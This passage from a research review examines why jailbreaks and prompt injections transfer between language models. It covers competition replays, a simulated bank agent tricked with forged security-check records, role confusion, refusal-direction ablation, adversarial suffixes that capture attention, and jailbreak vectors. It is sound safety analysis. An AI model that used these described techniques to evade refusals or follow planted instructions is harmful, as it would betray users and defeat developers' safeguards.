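Dividing the first by the second leaves $P(W)/P(R)$. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 that ratio is 8.5/0.5 = 17. Attacks would transfer from Opus to Gemini 17 times as readily as from Gemini to Opus, whatever made either model fail. (Participants chose what to try on each model, so the pools were only roughly the same.)

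The size of the transfer rate is more informative than its direction. If the two models' failures were unrelated, an attack that worked on $R$ would work on $W$ no more often than any other attack, so the transfer rate would equal $P(W)$. No model in the competition had a success rate above 8.5%, yet the Opus attacks worked on every other model at least 44% of the time. So failures are strongly correlated across models, including models from different developers.

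Both common weaknesses and differences in the quality of the attacks would produce that correlation. Many of the 272,000 attempts were presumably drafts with little chance against any model. These drafts lower the competition's success rates but not the transfer rates, because the replay used only attacks that had already worked against at least one model. Some scenarios were also easier than others. In the main rounds, participants beat Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and attacks in those scenarios were probably more likely to succeed against every model.

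Participants also reused their tricks, which makes it hard to say which model an attack was developed on. Someone who finds a trick that works on a weak model will try it on stronger ones. If it eventually works on Opus, the records list it as an Opus attack, although it may already have worked on several other models. Its later "transfer" to those models then partly reflects that earlier success. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all written by the same participant, that presented the situation as a simulation and worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the competition, so the replay largely measures how widely a few dozen people's favourite methods work.

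Success on a weakly defended target is also poor evidence of shared safety mechanisms, because almost any attack works on such a model. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, found several that succeeded more often on the target model than on the source model they were made for. Weaker defenses in the target can explain that difference, but similarity between the models can't.

The finding that models from one developer fail alike is less exposed to these problems, but it needs a better control. Sibling models are often about equally robust, which can make their results look alike even if different attacks beat them. For example, two models could each fail on 5% of attacks with none in common. Figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) show how strongly robustness clusters by developer. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15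 attempts was 2.0% to 5.9% for four recent Claude models, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% to 43.9% for three versions of GPT-5.6. A test of whether siblings share particular weaknesses would have to compare attacks from a sibling with attacks from an equally robust model by another developer, all on the same target.

Vulnerability can also change a lot from one model to the next in the same family. In the 2026 replay, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

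### A replay that included the failures

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) avoided part of the selection problem by replaying nearly every attack from a contest, whether or not it had worked. Participants had tried to talk an agent at a simulated bank into making payments that its rules didn't allow. Uchibeke ran 4,371 of their attacks on 14 models from eight developers. The results useful for studying transfer come from 2,809 attacks at the three levels where the rules allowed payments to some recipients and forbade others. An attack succeeded only if money reached a forbidden recipient, so a program could check the outcome without a judge.

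Very few attacks worked, and those that did usually worked on only one or two models. When Uchibeke sent only the attacker's final message, 10 attacks worked, each on exactly one model. When the models received the attacker's whole sequence of messages, 73 attacks worked on at least one model. Of these, 33 worked on one model, 28 on two, eight on three, three on four and one on five.

The models' failures are correlated here too, although these results seem to contradict those of the competition. The 73 attacks produced 130 successes. For a randomly chosen success, there is about a 9% chance that the same attack also worked on a randomly chosen model from the other 13. Across all the multi-message runs, an attack had only about a 0.35% chance of working on a given model. An attack that had worked once was therefore roughly 27 times as likely as an average attack to work on another model.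 The low transfer rate partly reflects how hard it was for an attack to succeed at all.

Most of the correlation probably comes from a single trick. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, the attacker's messages contained a forged record of a security check. These attempts produced 111 of the 130 successes, on seven models from five developers. They never worked on the other seven models, which included all three Claude models and both Gemini models. Among OpenAI's models, the trick worked on two versions of GPT-5.6 but not on GPT-6 Astra. An OpenAI filter blocked some of the prompts sent to Astra, so Astra's result may not be entirely due to the model.

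Among the seven vulnerable models, the forged record succeeded in about 15% of runs (111 of roughly 720). If all seven had the same weakness and each run had a 15% chance of success, 89% of the attacks that beat at least one model would beat only one or two. In the actual data, 73 attacks beat at least one model, and 84% of those beat only one or two. Uchibeke ran each attack once per model, so the attacks' failure to transfer among these seven provides little evidence about whether their weaknesses differ. The attacks never succeeded on the other seven models, which is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because a 15% success rate would have produced over a hundred successes there.

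The results also depend heavily on what counts as a success. At one level, the rules allowed documented payments to a single approved recipient. Of the 1,293 attacks at that level, 809 led all 14 models to request a payment, and in every case the money went to the approved recipient. If Uchibeke had counted every payment request as a successful attack, transfer would have seemed almost universal, even though the agents were mostly doing what their instructions permitted. (Uchibeke founded the company that sells the payment check tested in the study, but the transfer figures come from runs without that check.)

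### Obeying the wrong person

A prompt injection can use an instruction that would be harmless if it came from the user. One injection in the 2026 competition told an agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read. A model with an excellent mechanism for refusing requests about weapons could still mistakenly obey, because nothing in the instruction would activate that mechanism.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the internal cause of this mistake. Chat software labels each piece of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye and colleagues put the same passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the labels. They then gave it text that read like a user's message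 but carried the label for tool output. In four open models from three developers, the classifier's average probability that this text came from the user was still 76% to 88%, so the models' internal representation of a text's source depended largely on how the text was written.

This confusion predicted whether attacks worked. The team made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a private file, keeping the command the same and varying only the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts where the classifier scored the command as least like the user's to 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like the user's. If this explains why prompt injections transfer, the weakness the models share is in how they keep track of who is speaking. Finding the same error in four models doesn't show that the same circuit causes it in each.

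The separation isn't complete. A model that mistakes the source of a planted command can still resist it by recognising a familiar kind of attack, and this may use some of the same machinery as refusing a harmful request. Ye and colleagues also found that imitating a trusted source worked as a jailbreak for plainly harmful requests in ordinary chat, with success rising from 9% in the group with the least confusion to 90% in the group with the most. Some jailbreaks may therefore succeed because the model makes an error before it decides whether to refuse.

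The 2025 competition included attacks closer to ordinary jailbreaks, in which the user asks the agent directly for prohibited content such as scams or malicious code. These succeeded 4.8% of the time. Other direct attacks made agents break rules about privacy or prices that apply only to a particular job and come from the agent's instructions, not from safety training. Across all categories, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for planted instructions. The published transfer rates combine direct attacks with planted instructions, so a high rate could come mostly from the planted instructions.

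The competitions are good evidence that models from different developers are vulnerable to the same manipulation, but only indirect evidence about how models refuse.

### Avoiding refusal without producing harm

Tests on four generations of Google's open Gemma models used only harmful requests, so they bear more directly on refusal. Mitra (2026) published the first results in June 2026, in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, and published corrected figures in November. A program evolved the attacks from 400 harmful requests, combining six approaches, such as role-play and hypothetical questions, with several ways of encoding the text. For each combination of approach, encoding and type of harm, it kept the attack that a small language model scored highest. Mitra ran this search three times on each generation and replayed the resulting attacks on the other three generations.

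The table shows average rates, in percent, for three of the generations as targets. "Own attacks" were evolved on the target itself. A range covers the averages for attacks from the different source generations.

| Target | Not refused, own attacks | Not refused, transferred attacks | Harmful, own attacks | Harmful, transferred attacks | Harmful, plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4 | 49–52 | 21.3 | 4.7–7.9 | 5.2 |
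| Gemma 3 | 68.7 | 44–46 | 33.7 | 4.5–6.7 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9 | 14–18 | 12.3 | 1.4–2.8 | 4.6 |

In the June version, Mitra counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, and transfer looked common. The November version also requires harmful content, and by that measure the transfer rate between any two generations is 1.4% to 7.9%. Even these rates overstate the gain, because on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 transferred attacks produced harmful answers less often than the plain requests did. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different mixes of harm, but there is no sign of a substantial gain.

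Transferred attacks lose some of their ability to avoid refusal, but much more of their ability to produce harmful responses. On Gemma 3, they avoided refusal about two-thirds as often as attacks developed on that model. Of the resulting responses, 10% to 15% were harmful, compared with 49% for the attacks developed on Gemma 3.

Part of that ability may be trivial. In the June version, every copyright attack avoided refusal on the model it was evolved on, in all four generations, although most of the responses weren't harmful. Copyright is one of seven types of harm in the study, so if transferred copyright attacks also avoided refusal every time, they alone would account for about 14 percentage points of the non-refusal rate. That would be nearly all of the 14% to 18% on Gemma 4, but less than a third of the rates on Gemma 1 and Gemma 3. The non-refusal rate for plain requests would settle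 this, but the published baseline covers only harmful answers.

Errors by the judge also make the harmful rates harder to interpret. Mitra had a larger model check 46 high-scoring responses that the small judge had labelled harmful, and it agreed on 34 of them. The search kept the highest-scoring attacks, so it would also have kept some that scored well only because the judge was wrong, which inflates the harmful rate on a model's own attacks. Transferred attacks were not selected this way on the new target. Some of the drop from 33.7% to around 5% may therefore come from the judge making fewer mistakes. The two judges agreed on whether the model had refused for 96% of the responses, so the non-refusal figures are more reliable.

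Non-refusal is the more relevant measure for the shared-mechanism hypothesis, but it is ambiguous. Transferred attacks may have disabled refusal but left the target too impaired to give harmful answers, which would support the hypothesis. But the target could also produce this result with its refusal mechanism intact. A model asked for a fictional scene may write a harmless one, so there is nothing to refuse. A model given an encoded request may misread it and reply about something else. (Angell and colleagues found that attacks using a persona transfer far more often than those using a cipher.) A newer model may also recognise the danger and give a safe partial answer, which a judge would record as a non-refusal.

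A tester could rule out some of these possibilities by putting a harmless question with a known answer into the same role-play or encoding. If the target answers correctly, it can still interpret the prompt, and the attack hasn't made it much less capable. Testing whether the model still represents the original request as harmful requires examining its activations.

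## Measurements of the refusal direction while a suffix is at work

If a suffix works by disabling refusal, the model's activation along the refusal direction should fall when the suffix is present, and fall further when the attack succeeds. Arditi and colleagues found such a drop in one small model. Ball and colleagues looked for it in almost four million combinations of request and suffix, nearly all of which paired a suffix with the model it was made on. The results are good evidence about what happens inside a single model, but much weaker evidence about whether two models refuse in corresponding ways.

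### Erasing and adding the direction

A drop along some direction matters only if that direction controls behaviour. Arditi and colleagues tested this by changing activations while the model ran. To erase the direction, they removed each activation's component along it. If $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}}\cdot\mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

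"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" suppressed refusal by removing the refusal direction from the activations at every layer and every token. It induced refusal by adding the unscaled vector for that direction to the activations of every token at a single layer. Gemma 7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

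The 13 models ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from Alibaba, Google, Meta and 01.AI. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others from preference training. Erasing the refusal direction worked better on some families than on others. When Arditi and colleagues built the erasure into the weights of Qwen 7B, the success rate on 159 harmful requests rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. On Llama 2 7B it rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that contains safety guidelines. Without that prompt, the edited Llama 2's rate was 79.9%, while removing the system prompt made little difference to Qwen. Llama 2 therefore seems to have some way of declining requests that doesn't depend on the erased direction.

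The best vector also came from very different depths, layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B and layer 21 of 80 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. This doesn't prove that the two models form refusals at different depths, because the team picked each vector from a large set of candidates, and one from a neighbouring layer might have done almost as well.

Finding a single direction with so much control in each model, across four developers, is a nontrivial result. But the researchers ran the same procedure on each model separately, and it would find a vector in any model that handles harmful and harmless requests differently. They say it is unclear what these directions mean, and that the directions could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

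### One suffix on one model

Arditi and colleagues analyzed a single adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of the 13 models. They ran 128 harmful requests that the model refused, each without a suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then measured how closely the activation at the last token aligned with the refusal direction.

Alignment with the refusal direction was high for harmful requests without a suffix. Adding the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests, but it stayed high with random suffixes, so extra text alone doesn't cause the drop.

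To find the source of the drop, the team also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix added, they attended mostly to the suffix, and their contribution to the refusal direction shrank. A random suffix drew away much less of their attention.

Testing 128 requests shows the effect of this suffix fairly precisely, but not how much suffixes differ from one another. Arditi and colleagues list the restriction to "a single model and a single adversarial example" among their limitations. They didn't run the suffix on a second model in this analysis, so they have no data here on transfer.

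### How suffixes capture attention

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, studied the same shift of attention with many more suffixes. They made about 1,200 using Google's Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's text to mark the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these tokens, and a suffix can influence that token only through attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and prevented one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. The attacks consistently failed when the template tokens were blocked, but only occasionally when other groups were.

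The suffix might need the template tokens only to produce an agreeable first word, so the team repeated the test with the answer already opening in agreement. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the attacks. They also ran the experiment in reverse on 300 pairs, each with a failed and a successful attack on the same request. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

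To measure how strongly a suffix captures attention, they split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from earlier tokens. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the whole output at a given layer and $\mathbf{y}_S$ the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

$$D_S = \frac{\mathbf{y}_S\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\lVert\mathbf{y}\rVert^2}$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the suffix's dominance is 12/16 = 0.75.

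Adversarial suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including handwritten instructions to comply. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to be more dominant. At the layer where it was strongest, the correlation was 0.55 on Gemma 2 and 0.62 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The pattern remained when the team looked only at attempts the model had refused, so it isn't just a side effect of success.

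Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the capture by scaling down the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens to a tenth of their original strength. They tested this on sets of 1,500 prompts, chosen so that 60% succeeded before the change. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1 8B, while scores on general tests fell by about two points at most.

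These interventions are good evidence that suffixes depend on attention capture in models from three developers, but they don't show that capture is specific to refusal. The dominance score measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not its effect on the refusal direction. The suffixes were also unusually dominant when attached to harmless instructions, which suggests a general weakness in how models combine information from a prompt. The team made separate suffixes for each model and studied universality across requests, so a suffix that captures attention in Gemma 2 might not do so in Llama 3.1.

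### A regression on almost four million attempts

Ball and colleagues measured the refusal direction on a much larger scale, in Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. They took 100 harmful requests and made 100 suffixes for each by starting the search from different random seeds, for a total of 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 attempts per model. They used a language model to judge the responses, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its labels agreed with 98.65% of them. These figures are from the revised version of the paper, *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2026). The 2025 version had only 100 suffixes each for Vicuna and Llama 2.

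The study describes each attempt with three numbers, all computed from activations at the layer where the refusal direction was found. Write $\mathbf{a}_i$ for the activation on request $i$ alone, $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ for the activation once suffix $j$ follows it, and $\mathbf{r}$ for the refusal direction. Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates the direction before any attack:

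$$c_i = \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

Suffix push is the drop that the suffix causes:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{r} - \mathbf{a}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. If $\mathbf{a}^{\perp}$ is what remains of an activation after erasing its component along $\mathbf{r}$, then

$$\delta_{ij} = \lVert \mathbf{a}_{ij}^{\perp} - \mathbf{a}_i^{\perp} \rVert$$

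In the earlier toy example, the refusal direction is (4, 0) and the request has activation (4, 7), so its refusal connectivity is 16. If a suffix moves the activation to (1, 3), the dot product falls to 4, so the push is 12. The second coordinate changes from 7 to 3, so the orthogonal shift is 4. Another suffix might move the activation to (4, 2). Both suffixes move it a distance of 5, but the second leaves the component along the refusal direction unchanged, so its push is 0 and its orthogonal shift is 5.

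To see which of these numbers predict success, Ball and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that suffix $j$ works on request $i$, the model is

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2\Delta_{ij} + \beta_3\delta_{ij} + (\text{products of pairs}) + u_i + v_j$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The term $u_i$ accounts for some requests being easier than others for reasons the three numbers don't capture. The term $v_j$ does the same for suffixes, including any tendency shared by suffixes made for the same request. Without these terms, the regression would treat 10,000 attempts on one easy request as 10,000 independent observations. The team rescaled the three numbers so that each coefficient gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase when the other two are at their averages.

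| | Qwen2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measured features | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variation explained with $u_i$ and $v_j$ included | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

A larger suffix push clearly makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed in all four models. On Qwen2.5, a typical suffix has about a 3% chance of working on a typical request when all three features are average. Increasing the push by one standard deviation raises that chance to 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%, and the three features explain much less of the variation. Success on Llama 3.2 therefore depends mostly on properties of the requests and suffixes that these features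 don't measure.

In three of the four models, requests that strongly activate the refusal direction are harder to jailbreak. The results for orthogonal shift are less stable: its coefficient was positive in all four models in the 2025 version, but is negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 in the revised version. The team had added suffixes for those two models, but it had also changed the type of regression.

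The team also tested whether a suffix made for one request works better on requests with similar meaning. They measured similarity by the angle between the two requests' activations and added this measure to the regression. Its coefficients were 0.25 for Qwen2.5, −0.05 for Vicuna, 0.62 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for Llama 3.2, and the variation explained by the measured features changed by less than two percentage points in every model. Similarity in meaning therefore matters much less than how far the suffix moves the activation along the refusal direction.

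A regression can't establish that these features cause success, so Ball and colleagues tried changing one of them. They had Vicuna reword each request ten times, then checked whether an increase in refusal connectivity made the request harder to jailbreak. It did, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen2.5 and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so changes in connectivity account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation in success, respectively. Rewording also changes the text itself, and Vicuna's instructions allowed it to present a request as hypothetical, so the wording could have affected success without acting through the refusal direction. The paper's other intervention had only a small effect on success.

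### The evidence from two different models

Only two of the study's regressions concern transfer between models, and both use the same pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Each covers 9,900 attempts, 1% of the number in each single-model regression.

| | Llama 3.2 suffixes on Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 suffixes on Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
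| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |
| Variation explained by the measured features | 35% | 4% |

In attacks on Qwen2.5 with suffixes made on Llama 3.2, a suffix push one standard deviation above average raised the predicted chance of success from about 0.15% to 0.59%. In attacks on Llama 3.2 with suffixes made on Qwen2.5, no feature had a significant effect, and the estimate for suffix push had the wrong sign. Ball and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the very small number of successes on Llama 3.2, since a regression can't show what distinguishes successes when there are hardly any. The second result therefore isn't evidence against a shared mechanism, but the positive evidence comes from only one direction of transfer between two small models.

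Even that positive result doesn't compare the two models' mechanisms. The push in Qwen2.5 is measured along Qwen2.5's own refusal direction. The regression shows that suffixes from Llama 3.2 tend to work on Qwen2.5 when they lower Qwen2.5's refusal activity, much as Qwen2.5's own suffixes do. It contains no term for what the same suffixes did inside Llama 3.2, so the coefficients would look the same if they had worked there by a different mechanism.

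A closer test would compare the effects of one suffix in both models. If the linear conversion from model A's activations to model B's, with its matrix $M$ and offset, also holds for prompts with suffixes, subtracting the activation on the plain request cancels the offset:

$$\mathbf{a}_B(p+s) - \mathbf{a}_B(p) \approx M\,[\mathbf{a}_A(p+s) - \mathbf{a}_A(p)]$$

Here $p+s$ is the request followed by the suffix. Researchers could fit $M$ on ordinary prompts and check whether it predicts how each suffix shifts model B's activations, especially along B's refusal direction. A simpler check is to rank the suffixes by their push in each model and see whether the rankings agree. If suffixes with a large push in Llama 3.2 were no more likely than others to have a large push in Qwen2.5, that would seriously weaken the shared-mechanism hypothesis, even if push predicted success well within each model.

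### Whether the measurement restates the outcome

There is also a problem with suffix push inside a single model. Write $f_{ij}$ for the refusal activity that remains once the suffix is present, so that $f_{ij} = \mathbf{a}_{ij}\cdot\mathbf{r}$. The definition of push then becomes

$$\Delta_{ij} = c_i - f_{ij}$$

For any one request, $c_i$ is fixed, so a larger push is equivalent to lower remaining activity. The coefficient for push therefore shows that a model complies more often when its refusal activity is low just before it answers. That low activity may be little more than a sign that the model is about to comply.

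The way researchers choose the direction adds to this worry. Arditi and colleagues erased each candidate vector in turn and estimated how likely the model was to open its answer with a typical refusal word, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They kept the vector whose removal lowered this probability most, subject to other conditions, such as excluding the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might just block particular words. Ball and colleagues follow the same approach. The suffix search selects text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Because the direction and the suffix are both tuned to the first words of the answer, we should expect a successful suffix to reduce activity along the direction.

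*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) directly supports this concern. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template, grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. At that later token, harmful requests that the model accepted without any jailbreak grouped with the other accepted requests, so low refusal activity there can accompany compliance even when no attack is present.

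Zhao and colleagues also tried to separate harmfulness from refusal by intervention. They asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Adding the harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which they interpret as an unchanged judgment of harm. But a model might also use "No" to refuse, so the refusal direction could have favored that answer whatever the model's judgment. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, they wrote that the refusal direction mostly carries the signal to output refusal words. If so, it lies close to the final answer, and many different earlier causes could lower it.

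This weakens suffix push as evidence for the refusal explanation. A successful attack also leaves the model about to comply under the rival explanations, so its refusal activity would probably be low under those too.

Erasing or adding the refusal direction changes behaviour, so it is still more than a passive indicator. Not every direction that predicts refusal has this effect. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a study of a different kind of attack, Kwon (2026) found directions that partly predicted whether a model would refuse but could not be used to steer refusal. However, even a direction that affects refusal can act so late that every route to compliance passes through it.

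Some of the other measurements avoid the problem. Refusal connectivity is measured on the request before the suffix is added, so it can't reflect what the suffix did. It predicts success on three of the four models, although this may only mean that requests a model refuses less firmly are easier to jailbreak. Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison of refused attempts also avoids the problem, because all the attempts have the same outcome. Among them, the strength of attention capture still varies with how universal the suffix is.

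Another option is to measure earlier in the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a harmful prompt into a matching harmless one, for example from a question about making a bomb into one about making a cake, and recorded when this caused a refusal. Across 40 pairs of prompts, the effect was strong at the harmful word and at the tokens just after it, where it peaked in the middle layers. It was weaker by the last token. They found that this earlier pattern often persists when a suffix suppresses refusal activity at the end.

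Part of that persistence follows from the models' design, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so a suffix can't change any activation in the request before it. The activations that could have led to a refusal remain, but their effect is gone by the last token. A suffix must therefore act on how later tokens use that information, which fits the evidence on attention capture. Two models could show the same drop at the last token even if they carry the information there by different routes, so comparing their mechanisms requires tracing the route in each.

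## Comparisons of different kinds of jailbreak inside one model

Jailbreaks that use suffixes, role-play, rewording and computer code may not all work the same way. If a role-play prompt and a suffix both transfer between the same two models but exploit different mechanisms, the models share two weaknesses, and perhaps only one of those is in the refusal mechanism. Transfer can't be evidence for a single mechanism common to all models if attacks exploit several mechanisms within one model.

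Comparing attacks inside a single model is also easier than comparing models, because every activation uses the same coordinates.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried 25 types of jailbreak on four open chat models. For each type that worked well, they compared activations on the same harmful requests with and without the jailbreak. If $p_i$ is a plain request and $p_i^{(j)}$ is its version with jailbreak $j$, the jailbreak vector is the average difference over $n$ requests:

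$$\mathbf{v}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathbf{a}(p_i^{(j)}) - \mathbf{a}(p_i)\right]$$

The activations came from a middle layer, at the last token of the instruction. The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, but here both sets of requests are harmful and only the attack differs.

They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors with thousands of entries nearly always score close to 0. The jailbreak vectors mostly scored between 0.4 and 0.6 with one another. To interpret this, suppose that each vector is the sum of a part $\mathbf{u}$ common to all attacks and a part $\mathbf{w}_j$ specific to attack $j$, with all the parts at right angles. If the specific parts all have the same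 length $\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert$, the similarity of any two vectors is

$$\cos(\mathbf{v}_j,\mathbf{v}_k)=\frac{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 0.5 means that the part the attacks share is as long as the part specific to each attack.

The team next tested whether the vectors control behaviour. They collected 20 successful prompts of each type, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted one jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. They also added a vector while the model processed plain harmful requests. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length. The table gives success rates in percent, and each range covers the different jailbreak vectors.

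| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13.1 | 66.2 | 34–83 | 2.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–13.9 | 56.5 | 43–89 | 18.6 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4 | 61.3 | 27–93 | 0 |
| MPT 7B | 0–10.7 | 71.4 | 41–69 | 18.6 |

A vector from one type of attack stopped nearly all the others. For example, the vector from suffixes made for individual requests stopped every successful prompt of every type on the three models where the team tested it. Random vectors stopped 29% to 43% of the attacks, depending on the model, but partly by damaging the answers. In one set of prompts on Qwen, the random vector cut success to 30% by making the model produce broken fragments.

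An attack that asks for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic fitted the pattern least well. Its vector was less similar to the rest, and subtracting it from Vicuna 13B left 13.1% of the attacks working, compared with at most 3.9% for any other vector. But on Vicuna 7B, the least effective vector came from an attack that hides the request among unrelated tasks.

These results are weaker evidence of a common mechanism than they look. Subtracting a jailbreak vector moves the activation back towards its usual position for plain harmful requests, which the model refuses. A strong enough push towards refusal should stop any jailbreak, whatever its mechanism, just as adding the refusal direction made Gemma refuse a question about yoga. The test used only prompts that had jailbroken the model, so it can't show whether the subtraction undoes the attack or just forces a refusal. Subtracting the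 same vectors while the model answers harmless questions would help to show which it does.

The random vector is also a lenient control, because a random direction has little to do with anything in the prompt. A vector computed from rewordings that don't jailbreak the model would be a stricter control. The 25 types include suitable prompts, such as a version of one attack with its rules reversed, but the team made vectors only from attacks that worked. In the version published in 2026, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery write that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

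They also looked for what the attacks have in common by computing a "harmfulness vector" from harmful and harmless questions. At the token they used, this is much the same measurement as the refusal direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered activity along the vector in most of the models, though much less in MPT. But the size of the drop didn't match how well an attack worked. An attack that hides the request among poems caused one of the largest drops, yet on Vicuna 13B it succeeded on only 33% of requests. On Qwen, an evil persona caused a smaller drop and succeeded on 97%.

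### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The non-linear probes were small neural networks, which can also respond to combinations of entries.

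When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, Kirch and colleagues' probes were right more than 80% of the time on both Llama models and Mistral, and at least 70% of the time on Gemma and Qwen. The team then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time. On the omitted method, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only on Mistral, which had no explicit safety training. The team concludes that different jailbreaks rely on distinct features of the prompt rather than one universal direction.

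Probes may instead fail on a new attack method because they have learned to recognise the methods in their training data and how often each one works. If half the training prompts come from a method that succeeds 90% of the time and half from one that succeeds 10% of the time, a probe that only tells the two apart is right 90% of the time. It can't predict whether a third method will succeed, even if all three act on the model in the same way. Kirch and colleagues balanced successful and failed jailbreaks in the training data, but that prevents this shortcut only if the balance also holds within each method.

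They also tested whether the features found by the probes affect behaviour. While the model answered 100 plain harmful requests, they shifted its activations towards what a probe associated with success or with failure, limiting the shifts so that scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Shifts guided by a non-linear probe raised and lowered compliance more than those guided by a linear one, and at best nearly doubled the success rate.

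The features therefore have some causal influence. But these probes were trained on all the attack methods together, so the experiment doesn't show that each method uses its own feature. The advantage of the non-linear probes is also hard to interpret, because the linear method added the same vector to every activation, while the non-linear method recalculated its shift for each activation over repeated steps. This difference could make the non-linear method more effective even if the relevant features were linear.

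### How both results can hold

Jailbreak vectors are computed by comparing prompts with an attack to prompts without one, while probes are trained to distinguish attacks that succeed from attacks that fail. An effect that every attack has, whether or not it succeeds, will therefore appear in the jailbreak vectors but can't help a probe predict success.

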